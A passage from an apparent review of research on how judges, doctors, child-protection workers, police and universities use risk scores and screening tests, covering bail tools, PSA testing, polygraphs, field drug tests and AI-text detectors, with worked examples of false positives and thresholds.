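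The judges whom DeMichele and colleagues interviewed also had doubts about accuracy. Some asked whether facts that predict missed court dates elsewhere would predict them locally, and wanted this checked against local data. One judge guessed that judges are right 50% of the time, the tool about 60%, and the two together about 80%. The study didn't measure any of these figures. If the tool and the judge mostly use the same facts, there is little reason to expect combining them to help that much.

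Unlike judges who valued the tool only when it agreed with them, one judge took its result seriously even when it went against intuition. This judge found it hard to accept releasing someone charged with burglary, but acknowledged that data from a million cases showed little risk.

Williams (2019), in *Parsing Through Predictions*, interviewed 14 legal professionals in two California counties. Judges gave most weight to recent improvements in a defendant's life, then to simple facts such as the number of missed court dates, and least to the risk score. Since the score combines many of those simple facts, judges apparently preferred to weigh them themselves. They may also distrust the information used to calculate it. *Perceptions of Pretrial Risk Assessment* (2020) found that how much people in different court roles valued risk assessment tools depended on whether the items looked relevant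 and whether defendants' own statements were reliable.

### Tools that judges ignored

*Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) reports that judges in Pennsylvania hardly used the risk assessment that the state's sentencing commission had supplied for use in sentencing since July 2020. The assessment adds up points for age, sex, past convictions and similar facts to estimate the risk of another conviction within three years. Pruss interviewed 15 criminal court judges in five counties, along with probation officers and commission staff.

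The judges never saw defendants' risk scores. After years of public criticism, much of it about racial bias, the commission had removed the most controversial parts of the tool, leaving only a small box on a form. The box reads "Additional Information" if the defendant's risk is low or high, and "NA" if it is in between. The first message is a recommendation that the judge order a background report, in the hope that it will help identify people who could avoid prison.

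Only two of the 15 judges regularly looked at the box, and neither could remember it ever affecting a decision to order a report. The main reason was that it didn't help the judges, who already had settled habits, ordering reports for every trial case, only for serious ones, or almost never. Nearly half found the reports themselves unhelpful, because in many counties the reports contained little that a judge couldn't learn by talking to the defendant.

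Many judges also knew very little about the tool. Several asked Pruss to show them where it appeared on the form, and one, who didn't believe that the county used such a tool, phoned a supervising judge during the interview. The commission had planned six months of training, but the start of the pandemic disrupted it. More sessions might not have helped much, since another judge had an online training session running in the background while talking to Pruss.

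Distrust was a smaller reason for not using the tool. About half of the judges worried that it ignored a defendant's humanity, and some mentioned racial bias or thought experienced judges would do better without it. But judges usually raised these objections later in the interview, after Pruss asked about other concerns. Most of the judges wanted more data at sentencing, and some of those who ignored this tool strongly supported others. Pruss therefore attributes the lack of use mainly to organisational arrangements at the courts and the commission. The commission's own figures support the finding that the tool was little used, since judges ordered reports no more often after it was introduced.

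Garrett and Monahan found another practical obstacle in Virginia, a lack of adequate alternatives to prison. A risk assessment there identifies drug and property offenders who could safely receive such an alternative. Garrett and Monahan surveyed all 161 of the state's circuit judges, and 85 replied. About eight in ten said that the risk of reoffending should count in sentencing these offenders, and as many said they were familiar with the tool. About half always or almost always considered its result, and a third usually did. But seven in ten rated local alternatives, such as drug treatment, as less than adequate, and another 5% said such alternatives hardly existed.

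A judge can interpret a low-risk result correctly but have no suitable alternative sentence available. One judge reported that a first interview with the local mental health service took thirteen weeks to arrange. Three-quarters of the judges said that better alternatives would change their sentencing. This answer could be self-serving, since it blames others, but it is consistent with Garrett and Monahan's finding that judges imposed more alternative sentences in districts with more treatment available. That finding is a correlation, and those districts may differ in other ways.

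Some judges didn't believe in the tool. One paid very little attention to the worksheets and said, "I also don't go to psychics." New judges' training on the tool consisted of two slides in a 26-slide presentation.

### Blame for a missed case

Before a trial, a judge can err by releasing someone who then commits a crime or by detaining someone who would have stayed out of trouble. Several of the judges Esthappan interviewed worried much more about the first mistake. One said that every judge who sees a news story about such a release thinks it could have been them. Judges in one county spoke of a "newspaper rule" against making a decision today that would put them in the newspaper tomorrow. Judges in two of the four counties also had to stand for re-election.

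Judges faced no comparable pressure over needless detention, partly because it is almost impossible to prove. As DeMichele and colleagues point out, a person in jail cannot miss a court date or commit a new crime outside, so nobody can tell whether detaining them was a mistake. Judges therefore see their false negatives but not their false positives, and may come to think they are too lenient even if they detain far too many people.

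Fear of blame can lower the action threshold without changing anyone's estimate of the risk. Suppose a judge thinks that preventing a crime does three times as much good as detaining a harmless person does harm. By the formula in the first section, she should detain anyone whose risk is above 25%. If fear of blame doubles the weight she gives to a missed case, the threshold falls to about 14%. She will then detain someone with a 20% risk, although by her own values she should release that person. Researchers would not detect this effect with a questionnaire about probabilities.

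Doctors describe a similar pressure. *General Practitioners' Experiences of, and Responses to, Uncertainty in Prostate Cancer Screening* (Pickles, Carter and colleagues, 2016) reports interviews with 40 general practitioners in Australia and 29 in the United Kingdom about a blood test for prostate-specific antigen, a protein that can indicate prostate cancer. Testing men without symptoms may prevent a small number of deaths. But the test can't distinguish aggressive cancers from harmless ones, and treatment can leave men impotent or incontinent.

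Some of the Australian doctors ordered the test partly to protect themselves. One would probably send a man for it for fear that "somebody would sue me if I didn't". A man made impotent by unnecessary treatment is unlikely to complain, because he will usually believe the treatment saved his life.

*Dilemmas of medical overuse in general practice* (Opdal, Meland and Hjörleifsson, 2019) reports on four focus groups with 28 Norwegian general practitioners, 17 of them trainees. Doctors described missed cases that had changed how they worked. One experienced doctor had seen an ear infection with mild symptoms turn into a serious illness, and had since checked nearly every patient's ears. Another had a patient who came in with a cough and died of a blood clot in the lung. One such case is almost no evidence of how common the disease is, but it makes the harm of missing it vivid.

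Doctors can also expect praise for finding disease. One participant knew the prostate test wasn't appropriate for men without symptoms, but admitted hoping for compliments from the specialist for catching a cancer early. Patients added to the pressure. One woman with a chronic disease threatened to change doctors unless she got more scans and examinations. Her doctor believed the tests were futile but gave in because it was easier than refusing.

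The groups described harm from false positives. In one case, a doctor ordered blood tests for a patient with mild symptoms of depression, and a liver value came back slightly high. The false alarm led to more tests and a referral to specialists, which made the patient more anxious. Many of the doctors knew about such harm but still felt pressure to test. Some trainees didn't accept that there was a dilemma, and one said that for him there was no such thing as overtesting.

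One Australian doctor told Pickles and colleagues that he had "no sleepless nights" about missing a cancer. British doctors expressed much less uncertainty than Australian ones about whether to test. They had a clear national policy against screening men without symptoms, a standard leaflet for men who asked, and fixed rules for referral. Pickles and colleagues think the policy eased the burden on individual doctors. This is plausible because a doctor who follows a national rule is easier to defend. But British men also asked for the test less often, so policy may not explain the whole difference.

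British guidance covered men with symptoms or abnormal results but not healthy men with normal results, so some doctors weren't sure whether these men could stop worrying or should come back in a few years. Some Australian doctors found normal results reassuring and tested the same men every year in the hope of getting another normal result.

### Sharing responsibility with a score or a specialist

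A risk score can also protect the person who uses it. In most of the hearings that Esthappan watched, the judge began by announcing that a statistically validated risk assessment guided the day's decisions. When judges departed from a score, they often used the phrase "despite the" score and then gave a brief reason. The protection this offers depends on both the score and the decision:

| Score | If the judge releases someone who then offends | If the judge detains someone |
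|---|---|---|
| Low | The judge can point to the score | Little criticism, even though the score favoured release |
| High | Critics can say that the judge ignored a warning | Little criticism, and the score supports the decision |

A low score can therefore make releasing a defendant less politically risky for the judge, while a high score makes it riskier. But judges still face almost no political consequences for detaining someone with a low score. Whether the tool increases detention overall depends on how many defendants get each score and how much judges care about criticism, which these interviews can't measure.

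Doctors have more people to share responsibility with. Some of the Australian doctors referred men to a urologist as soon as a result fell in the range where its meaning is disputed, and one did so even for some results well within the normal range. Others left the decision entirely to the patient. Some practices automatically sent men a reminder and the form when their next test was due, so the doctor didn't have to discuss the matter again.

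Handing over the decision doesn't make the result clearer, and a referral can expose the patient to further tests. But asking for help can be sensible. Other doctors in the study consulted colleagues or specialists about unclear results but kept managing the patient themselves. They also told patients that experts disagreed. These doctors felt more burdened by the uncertainty than doctors who handed over the decision or relied only on their own judgement.

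The Norwegian groups also favoured openness about uncertainty. One doctor explained to a patient with back pain that a scan could lead to surgery with real risks and little benefit, and they decided together to wait. This approach succeeded in every example the doctors gave, but they chose the examples themselves and might not have mentioned a case that ended with a missed cancer.

Many judges, by contrast, insisted that responsibility was theirs alone. One of Pruss's judges said they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot". A judge in DeMichele's study stressed that the tool was only a tool and that judges had the final word. These statements don't fit well with the idea that officials are eager to use a score to avoid responsibility. A judge who generally accepts sole responsibility could still cite the score in a controversial case, as one of Esthappan's judges admitted doing.

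### Lack of time

A single number is more attractive when time is short. One of Esthappan's judges said that he normally tried to find out why a defendant's score was high before deciding whether to agree with it. But when he had just run into the courtroom without preparing, he turned straight to the number, even though he was then least able to notice an error in it.

Time pressure can also make people ignore a result. In Pennsylvania, a background report could take 60 days or longer, and one judge interviewed by Pruss refused to keep a defendant in jail for another eight weeks just because a computer program recommended getting more information. Following that recommendation would have slowed the court down, whereas following a pretrial score speeds up a hearing, so people who are short of time seem to choose whichever response is quicker.

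Virginia's judges raised a related objection when Garrett and Monahan asked about a possible rule requiring them to explain in writing why they had refused a low-risk offender an alternative sentence. Six in ten thought the rule would lead to more alternative sentences, yet two-thirds opposed it. One estimated that each explanation would take three to ten minutes. The judges' dislike of losing discretion may also have contributed, but doubt that the rule would have any effect evidently wasn't their reason for opposing it.

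Clinicians in a hurry may not reach the figures they need in a review of a diagnostic test's accuracy. Zhelev, Garside and Hyde (2013), in *A qualitative study into the difficulties experienced by healthcare decision makers*, asked 21 people in the United Kingdom to think aloud while reading a long review of this kind. Eight were clinicians, and the others were researchers, health economists and policy makers. All had to imagine they were preparing advice for a committee. Two general practitioners and a radiologist, none of them academics, said they would read only the summary at the front in real life. They lacked the time to read such papers and found the methods irrelevant or too difficult.

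### Misreadings of a review

Reading only the summary left early mistakes uncorrected. One physiotherapist read in a review that physical examinations for a slipped disc might perform better in combination. This referred to combinations of physical examinations, but she thought it meant a physical examination together with a scan, which was actually part of the reference standard. She skipped most of the methods and results, and still had the same misunderstanding when she finished.

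Several others similarly misunderstood the reference standard. They were used to reviews that compare treatments, so they assumed the review was comparing two tests to see which was better. The radiologist confused sensitivity with the positive predictive value, even with a table of test results drawn on paper. Some readers thought a sensitivity range reaching 1.00 was a bad sign, although 1.00 is a perfect score. They were applying a rule from treatment studies, where a range of uncertainty that includes 1 can mean the treatment made no difference.

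Readers did better with one of the three reviews, which gave results as natural frequencies as well as percentages. It concerned a blood test for a dangerous fungal infection in people with weak immune systems, and it compared two cut-offs for calling a result positive. A lower cut-off catches more infections but also produces more false alarms. The bottom row follows from the counts above it:

| Per 100 patients, 8 of them infected | Cut-off of 0.5 | Cut-off of 1.5 |
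|---|---|---|
| Infections missed | 2 | 3 |
| Patients treated unnecessarily | 17 | 5 |
| Positive predictive value | 6 of 23 (26%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |

One health economist could not remember the difference between sensitivity and specificity but understood these counts immediately. The counts also show that the lower cut-off finds one more infection but leads to 12 more unnecessary treatments. It is therefore better only if the benefit of treating an infected patient is at least 12 times the harm of treating an uninfected one. A reader given only the two sensitivities and specificities would have to work this out.

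This finding is consistent with the randomised trials of natural frequencies but is weaker evidence than those trials, because only six people read the review with the counts, and the other two reviews differed from it in subject, layout and difficulty.

### How forensic experts report uncertainty

People who write reports also think about how others will use them. In the United States, several scientific bodies have urged fingerprint examiners since 2009 to stop claiming certainty and to express their findings as probabilities. *Probabilistic reporting and algorithms in forensic science* (Swofford and Champod, 2022) describes an earlier survey of examiners' objections. The most common were that defence lawyers might use probabilities to create reasonable doubt and that jurors might not understand them. About a third of the examiners who still reported in categorical terms seemed open to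 changing but hesitated.

The worry about jurors is reasonable, given how badly people in the previous section handled such figures, but the worry about defence lawyers is harder to justify. If a method makes errors, a lawyer who says so is giving the jury information it needs. An examiner who leaves out the uncertainty to prevent this is making a decision about the verdict that the court should make.

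People can also keep misunderstanding a term after it has been redefined. A standard proposed for American fingerprint examiners in 2018 kept the word "identification" but redefined it as a verbal form of the likelihood ratio. Examiners were no longer supposed to claim that a print could have come from only one person, but a juror who hears "identification" will probably still take it to mean that.

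Swofford and Champod interviewed judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, laboratory managers and academics, three of each, about these issues. They report mixed reactions to the reforms. Some people expect more rigorous evidence, while others object that defendants can't properly challenge the output of software whose workings they can't inspect. Swofford and Champod chose participants who were prominent in debates about forensic science, and sometimes asked them to respond to what earlier participants had said. This suited a study of the arguments, but we can't infer what most judges think from interviews with three well-informed ones.

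### Volunteers and their explanations

Most people in these studies volunteered, so they may not be typical. Zhelev and colleagues invited about 1,200 people, and fewer than 5% offered to be interviewed. Those who did tended to know more than average about test accuracy, so ordinary readers would probably have found the reviews even harder. Pruss approached 86 judges, interviewed 15, and suspects that those 15 were unusually interested in risk tools. If even they ignored Pennsylvania's tool, other judges probably did too. Some judges declined to be interviewed because they knew nothing about the tool.

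The way researchers ask questions can also shape the answers. Before the Norwegian focus groups met, Opdal and colleagues emailed the participants to ask for examples of unnecessary testing, which assumed that it happened. They acknowledge that they can't know how honest the doctors were, but they are somewhat reassured that some trainees denied that overtesting exists, since people trying to please the researchers would be unlikely to say that. Pickles and colleagues, by contrast, hadn't planned to ask about uncertainty. The doctors in that study brought it up themselves, which makes it more likely that it troubled them.

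A more basic problem is that people may justify a decision rather than describe how they reached it. Nine of Pruss's 15 judges said, without prompting, that judges don't like being told what to do, but none of the nine thought this was true of themselves. Seven said their own sentencing was better than other judges'. A judge who says a score merely confirmed her decision may be right, but she may not know whether the score influenced her before she made up her mind.

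Interviewees' statements are somewhat easier to believe when they are unflattering to the speaker. The Norwegian doctor who ordered tests he thought were futile, and the judge who cited a score to justify an unpopular decision, had little to gain by admitting it. But we can't tell from their accounts how often they did these things.

Recording people while they work avoids some of these problems, though people probably read more carefully than usual with a researcher and a camera in the room. Zhelev's physiotherapist misunderstood the review without realising it. If an interviewer had only asked her about it afterwards, she would have confidently given the wrong answer, and an interviewer who hadn't read the review would have had no reason to doubt her.

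## Court, child-protection and police records

These records cover thousands of decisions that officials made in real cases rather than in research studies. They can show how often officials follow a screening result, but they rarely include the officials' own estimates of the risk.

### Kentucky's bail recommendations

Kentucky has scored defendants' risk before trial since 1976. In March 2011 it adopted a version with 12 questions, such as whether the defendant had another case pending. Judges heard only whether the risk was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more). In June 2011 a new law required judges to consider this level, and recommended that they set no money bail (a sum that a defendant must post to leave jail) for defendants at low or moderate risk. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports that 90% of cases in the months before the law had a low or moderate score,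 but judges set no money bail in only 32% of these.

The legal scholar Megan Stevenson analysed more than a million Kentucky cases in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). After the state's risk-assessment law took effect, judges set money bail much less often, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly. Missed court dates and new crimes also rose. The changes in bail and release faded over the next few years as judges drifted back to their old habits. In *Man and Machine* (2026), Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review a study of sentencing in Virginia that likewise found a risk tool's influence declined over time. They take this as a sign that judges aren't coming to depend on such tools.

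*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) separates the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction. Kentucky's judges could already see defendants' risk levels before a June 2011 law added recommendations. Defendants with 13 and 14 points are nearly alike, but after the law only those with 13 came with a recommendation against money bail. The gap between the two groups then widened, although it should have stayed the same if judges cared only about the prediction.

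Some judges may have ignored the risk levels until the law required them to consider them, which would inflate the estimated effect of the recommendation. Albright estimated that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases. After accounting for the remaining cases, the recommendation increased decisions without money bail by 30% to 40% among borderline cases. Such decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people facing minor charges with no risk factors. Judges learned nothing new from the label in these cases, because any judge could see that these people were low-risk.

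Albright thinks the recommendation worked by reducing the blame judges would face, because the legislature shares responsibility if a defendant released on its advice commits a crime. This fits what judges told interviewers about their fear of bad press, but the court records don't contain judges' reasons, and some may have just done what the legislature asked. Under either explanation, the recommendation changed how much risk judges would accept when releasing someone, but not their estimate of that risk.

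Among defendants with low or moderate scores, decisions without money bail rose by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Most of this difference arose because judges who saw more Black defendants followed the recommendation less, rather than from differences within each judge's cases. Stevenson's results are compatible with this, since she found no effect on racial disparities in detention after allowing for different regional trends.

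Kentucky may not be typical. Lawson and colleagues (2024) reviewed 21 articles on whether risk tools widen disparities in legal decisions. Ten found no added disparity, eight found a reduction and three found harm, though only one of those three scored well for quality.

### Missing outcomes for people in jail

Stevenson and Albright could count how often judges followed a recommendation. Finding out whether a judge was right to reject one is much harder, because nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. If a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of the 80 are arrested again or miss court, we still don't know how many of the other 20 would have done the same.

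| | Would stay out of trouble | Would get into trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Released (80) | 68 | 12 |
| Detained (20) | Unknown | Unknown |

The judge has 12 false negatives, but the number of false positives could be anywhere from 0 to 20, and the base rate anywhere from 12% to 32%. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Assuming that detained people would have behaved like released people with the same risk score may be wrong, because the judge may have detained them for a reason that the score leaves out. They could be more dangerous than their scores indicate if that reason was, for example, a threat against a witness, but no more dangerous than the released people if the judge reacted to something irrelevant.

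The same gap affects studies of the scores themselves. A review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found that six pretrial tools had an "area under the curve" between 0.64 and 0.73. Given one defendant who got into trouble and one who didn't, such a tool ranks the first as riskier about 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures can describe only defendants whom judges released. Even for them, an arrest is an imperfect reference standard, since many crimes never lead to one and police look harder in some places than in others.

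Researchers can get around this problem in courts that assign cases to judges more or less at random. Each judge then sees similar defendants, but some judges release more of them. Suppose that, among people with low scores, 10% get into trouble under judges who release 80% of them, and 11% under judges who release 90%. Extending that trend to a judge who releases everyone gives an estimate of 12% for the whole group, including the people whom stricter judges detained. The estimate is most reliable when some judges release nearly everyone, because the trend then doesn't have to be extended far.

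### Judges who override the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) applied this method to 37,855 cases that 62 judges heard in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release a defendant and 54% of its recommendations to detain one.

A strict judge may override the algorithm because she is less willing to take risks, which isn't a prediction error. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with a hypothetical version of the algorithm that released the same share of defendants. If a judge released 80%, the algorithm released the 80% with the lowest scores. Any difference in outcomes then comes from whom they released, not how many, so the comparison tests only the judge's ranking of the risks and sets aside what the first section called her action threshold.

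On average, the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm, an increase of 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides no better than random choices. The other 10% or so were more accurate than the algorithm, and they also tended to do better on racial fairness.

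Because of the missing outcomes, these results depend heavily on the extrapolation. Without it, anywhere from none to all of the detained defendants might have got into trouble, and the share of judges who did worse could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. But the main result changed little when Angelova and colleagues extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best case beyond that point, with at least 87% of judges still doing worse. The result was also similar whether they counted all misconduct, counted only violent crime, or weighted each offence by its cost to society, so the weaker judges probably weren't just pursuing a different goal.

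Better and worse judges used the facts the algorithm used in nearly the same way, but differed in how they used other information. Worse judges were less likely to release people with an out-of-state address or no telephone number, although neither did much to predict trouble. They were more likely to release people with aggravating factors, such as a perceived threat to others, which did predict it. Years of experience made no clear difference, but former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges.

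The worse judges also overreacted to single cases. After they heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants fell by up to about 12 percentage points, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024). The better judges showed no such drop. The case provided almost no information about the next defendant, and the stricter decisions mainly affected people with low risk scores. These judges resemble the Norwegian doctor who began checking nearly every patient's ears after one bad infection, though in their case records show the change in behaviour.

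Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an earlier study by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) that found similar inconsistency. Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%. They gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of minor offences and to treat low-risk people accused of serious ones as dangerous. In a simulation, letting an algorithm choose whom to release could have cut crime (mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7%, or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%.

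Both studies compare judges with an algorithm that makes the decision itself. No court in either study let an algorithm decide, and a judge who sees a good prediction may still make the same choices as before.

### A trial that randomised the score

The most direct test is to show judges the score in some cases and withhold it in others. Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, did this in Wisconsin with the Public Safety Assessment, the nine-fact tool from the earlier interviews. The judge received the tool's recommendation in a randomly chosen subset of 1,891 cases.

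Randomisation partly solves the problem of missing outcomes. Suppose each group contains 1,000 defendants, and the judge releases 700 in each without cash bail. In the group without scores, 140 of the 700 commit a new crime, compared with 120 in the group with scores. Because defendants were assigned at random, each group should contain about the same number of people who would offend if released. The judge must therefore have set cash bail for about 20 more of them in the group with scores. Since 300 people in each group were given cash bail, about 20 fewer harmless people had to post it. Nobody knows how many false positives there were in either group, but the difference between the groups is enough to tell whether the scores helped.

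In the real trial, the scores didn't make the judges' cash bail decisions significantly more accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges who saw the recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but that rates of false positives and false negatives didn't differ significantly between these judges and the other group. As in the earlier survey of judges, agreement with the recommendations isn't enough to show that they influenced the decisions.

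A trial of this size could easily have missed a true benefit of two or three percentage points, given that about 30% of defendants had one of the main outcomes and assuming the two groups were roughly equal in size. The same judges also handled cases with and without scores, so they might have learned the tool's rules from the scores they saw and applied them to the other cases.

An earlier paper on the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect in preliminary data, though the scores may have made judges more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men with high scores. The trial also compared judges who had no score with the tool acting alone. The judges did better, as the tool would have imposed cash bail on more people who didn't need it. In the mid-Atlantic city, most judges did worse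 than the algorithm, so whether overrides help seems to depend on the tool and the judge.

Other evidence on how these tools affect decisions is plentiful but weak. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies in which courts with risk tools locked up fewer people and saw slightly less reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Little research examines why judges depart from pretrial scores. Knes, Lowder and colleagues (2025) set out to address this gap in *Multi-study examination of criminal-legal professionals' use of risk assessments in pretrial decision-making*. *Triage Score* (2026) uses a newer randomised trial in Utah, where the researchers have all the information the judges had, including the police's written grounds for each arrest. This makes it safer to compare detained defendants with released ones, because the two groups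 are less likely to differ in ways the researchers can't see.

### A faulty score at a child-protection hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers take reports of suspected child abuse or neglect and decide which ones to investigate. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses county records about the family to score, from 1 to 20, the risk that the authorities will later remove the child from home. The highest scores lead to an investigation by default, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case instead.

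After the launch, a technical fault caused the software to miscalculate some inputs, so workers unknowingly saw some scores that were too high and others that were too low. This accidentally created a test that no agency would run on purpose. Researchers could later calculate the correct scores and compare them with what the workers had seen and done.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares how child-protection workers responded to correct and incorrect scores from a screening tool. Their decisions changed after the tool was introduced, which indicated that they were using it. They were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even among the highest scores, where overriding the tool meant going to a supervisor.

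In laboratory studies of automation bias, people often follow a computer's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The Allegheny workers had heard the caller's account, which the tool didn't use, and could look up much of the family's history themselves. They therefore had reason to doubt a very high score for a family with almost no record, and couldn't have noticed the fault from the score alone.

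It is encouraging that workers followed wrong scores less often, but they still followed some, and some of these may have led to a needless investigation or a missed one. "Wrong" here means different from what the tool should have displayed. A correctly calculated score can still be badly mistaken about a child, and the study can't show whether workers notice that kind of error. Later records don't settle whether the worker or the score was right, because abuse may stay hidden if nobody investigates a call, and whether a child leaves home depends partly on the agency's decision to investigate.

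A later study of the same tool, which Pruss cites, found that the workers' judgement also narrowed the gap between Black and white children in how often reports led to an investigation. The gap was 20% for the tool alone and 9% for the workers' actual decisions (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022). In Kentucky, by contrast, departures from the recommendations had widened a racial gap.

### Guilty pleas after roadside drug tests

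A police officer who finds a suspicious powder can drop a little into a pouch of chemicals and watch for a colour change. The usual test for cocaine contains cobalt thiocyanate, which turns blue in contact with the drug. But it also turns blue with more than 80 other compounds, including some acne medicines and household cleaners, as Gabrielson and Sanders reported for ProPublica in 2016. A blue result therefore means the powder might be cocaine. To identify it, a laboratory has to separate the sample into its components and analyse each one.

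Cases often end before the cheap screening test is followed by an accurate laboratory check, though the pairing is sensible in principle. Laboratory results can take weeks or months, and a defendant who can't afford bail may have to wait for them in jail. If the prosecutor offers a short sentence in return for a guilty plea, even an innocent person may get home sooner by accepting.

In Houston in 2010, police tested a crumb from the floor of Amy Albritton's car, and the test turned blue, indicating an illegal drug. Within days she pleaded guilty in return for a 45-day sentence. The laboratory later found no illegal drug in the crumb.

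The Quattrone Center, a research centre on errors in criminal justice at the University of Pennsylvania, published a national study of these tests in 2024, *Guilty Until Proven Innocent*. Nearly 90% of the prosecutors it surveyed said they allowed guilty pleas without laboratory confirmation. About two-thirds of the laboratories said nobody asked them to examine the sample when there was a plea agreement. The centre estimated that police use colour tests in about 773,000 drug arrests a year, and that about 30,000 of the people arrested have no illegal drugs.

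If the estimate is right, about 4% of these arrests are mistaken, so roughly 96% of the positive results behind them are correct. These results are far more likely to be correct than a positive mammogram, mainly because officers tend to test things that already look suspicious. A positive result may well be enough to justify sending the powder to a laboratory, but a conviction needs much stronger evidence. When a defendant pleads guilty without laboratory confirmation, the conviction rests on evidence that may only be strong enough to justify further testing. The estimate of 30,000 mistaken arrests is uncertain because nobody knows the tests' true error rate in the field. If the error rate were twice as high as assumed, there would be about 60,000.

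Guilty pleas help keep that error rate unknown. Many laboratories never test the sample once a defendant has pleaded guilty, so any false positive stays in the records as a correct result. The laboratory in Houston's Harris County was unusual in continuing to test samples after the plea. It found so many without illegal drugs that courts have since cleared more than a hundred people. In 2015 the county's prosecutors began waiting for the laboratory's report before accepting such pleas. A county whose laboratory stops testing after a plea would have no exonerations of this kind, so it would look more accurate than Harris County.

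### Polygraphs and rare spies

A polygraph records a person's breathing, pulse and sweating during questioning, and an examiner looks for signs of deception. American security agencies use it to screen staff, almost none of whom are spies. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, worked out what this would mean for 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. The calculation assumes that the polygraph is more accurate than the Academies thought likely in real screening. An agency can choose a suspicious cut-off, which fails many people, or a friendly one, which fails few. The last row follows from the counts:

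| | Suspicious cut-off | Friendly cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Innocent employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Innocent employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.5% | 4.9% |

With the suspicious cut-off, the agency has to investigate about 200 people for each spy it finds. With the friendly one it investigates about 20, but it misses most of the spies. Moving from the friendly cut-off to the suspicious one catches six more spies and fails 1,559 more innocent people, or about 260 for each extra spy. By the threshold formula, that is worthwhile only if catching a spy does at least 260 times as much good as failing an innocent employee does harm. An agency could reasonably accept this if failing leads to another interview, but it is much harder to justify if failing ends a career.

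Passing the test means little with either cut-off. With the friendly cut-off, passing lowers an employee's chance of being a spy from 0.10% to 0.08%. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraphs while he was selling secrets to the Soviet Union.

The Academies concluded that the polygraph wasn't accurate enough for agencies to rely on it in screening employees. Supporters reply that it also deters spies and prompts confessions, which the table doesn't include. Both effects depend on people believing that the machine can detect lies, whether or not it can.

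The agencies drew different conclusions. The Department of Energy, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, first proposed to keep its programme largely unchanged. After criticism it planned to test far fewer people, and a 2006 rule ended general screening where there was no specific reason to test someone, though it kept some random tests. The CIA and the National Security Agency went on testing applicants and staff. They may have placed more value on catching a spy or feared being blamed for missing one, but we can't tell which from their decision to keep testing.

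### AI-text detectors at universities

Universities faced a similar problem when software companies began to sell detectors for essays written by AI. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, works through an imaginary detector with a sensitivity and specificity of 95% each:

| Per 10,000 essays | 1% written by AI | 50% written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI essays flagged | 95 | 4,750 |
| Human essays flagged | 495 | 250 |
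| Flags that are correct | 16% | 95% |

The first column shows why a flag shouldn't be trusted on its own, but few lecturers today would believe that only 1% of essays involve AI. In the second column, 95% of the flags are correct, but automatic punishment would still be unjustified because the university would accuse 250 students who wrote their own work, about half as many as in the first column.

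Real detectors can also do much worse for some students than for others. Schnell describes a 2023 experiment in which Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays that non-native speakers had written without AI. The average false positive rate was 61.3%, and 89 of the essays were flagged by at least one detector. Detectors of that time often treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%, even though AI had now helped write the essays. Those detectors are now old, and Jiang and colleagues later built detectors for one standardised exam that separated human from ChatGPT essays almost perfectly, with no sign of bias against non-native speakers. But a detector that works on one exam may fail on other kinds of writing.

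The output is also easy to misread. A lecturer who sees "98% AI-generated" will probably take it as the chance that the student cheated, but it could be the share of sentences that look AI-written, or a score that the software has merely converted into a percentage. Even a true probability would depend on how common AI essays were in the collection the company used to calibrate the detector.

Some universities estimated the number of false positives before they acted. In August 2023 Vanderbilt University switched off the detector made by Turnitin, whose software checks student work for plagiarism. Turnitin had said that the detector's false positive rate was 1%. Vanderbilt had submitted 75,000 papers the previous year, so it calculated that the detector could have wrongly flagged about 750 of them.

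The Australian Catholic University acted on flags from Turnitin's AI detector before investigating them. It recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, most of them about AI, according to Australia's ABC News, and dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigating. It stopped using the detector in March 2025. The detector's error rate can't be calculated from the dismissals, because some students the university cleared may have used AI and some it punished may not have. Universities usually can't establish who wrote an essay as reliably as a laboratory can identify a powder.

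## Experiments on rare targets, false alarms and computer advice

Most of the people in the questionnaires and experiments judged one result at a time. A radiologist in a screening programme reads thousands of mammograms a year, and an airport security officer looks at thousands of bags, nearly all of them harmless. They learn from the work how rare cancers and weapons are. Psychologists have studied how this repetition affects judgement, and they usually don't find base-rate neglect.

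### Missing what is rare

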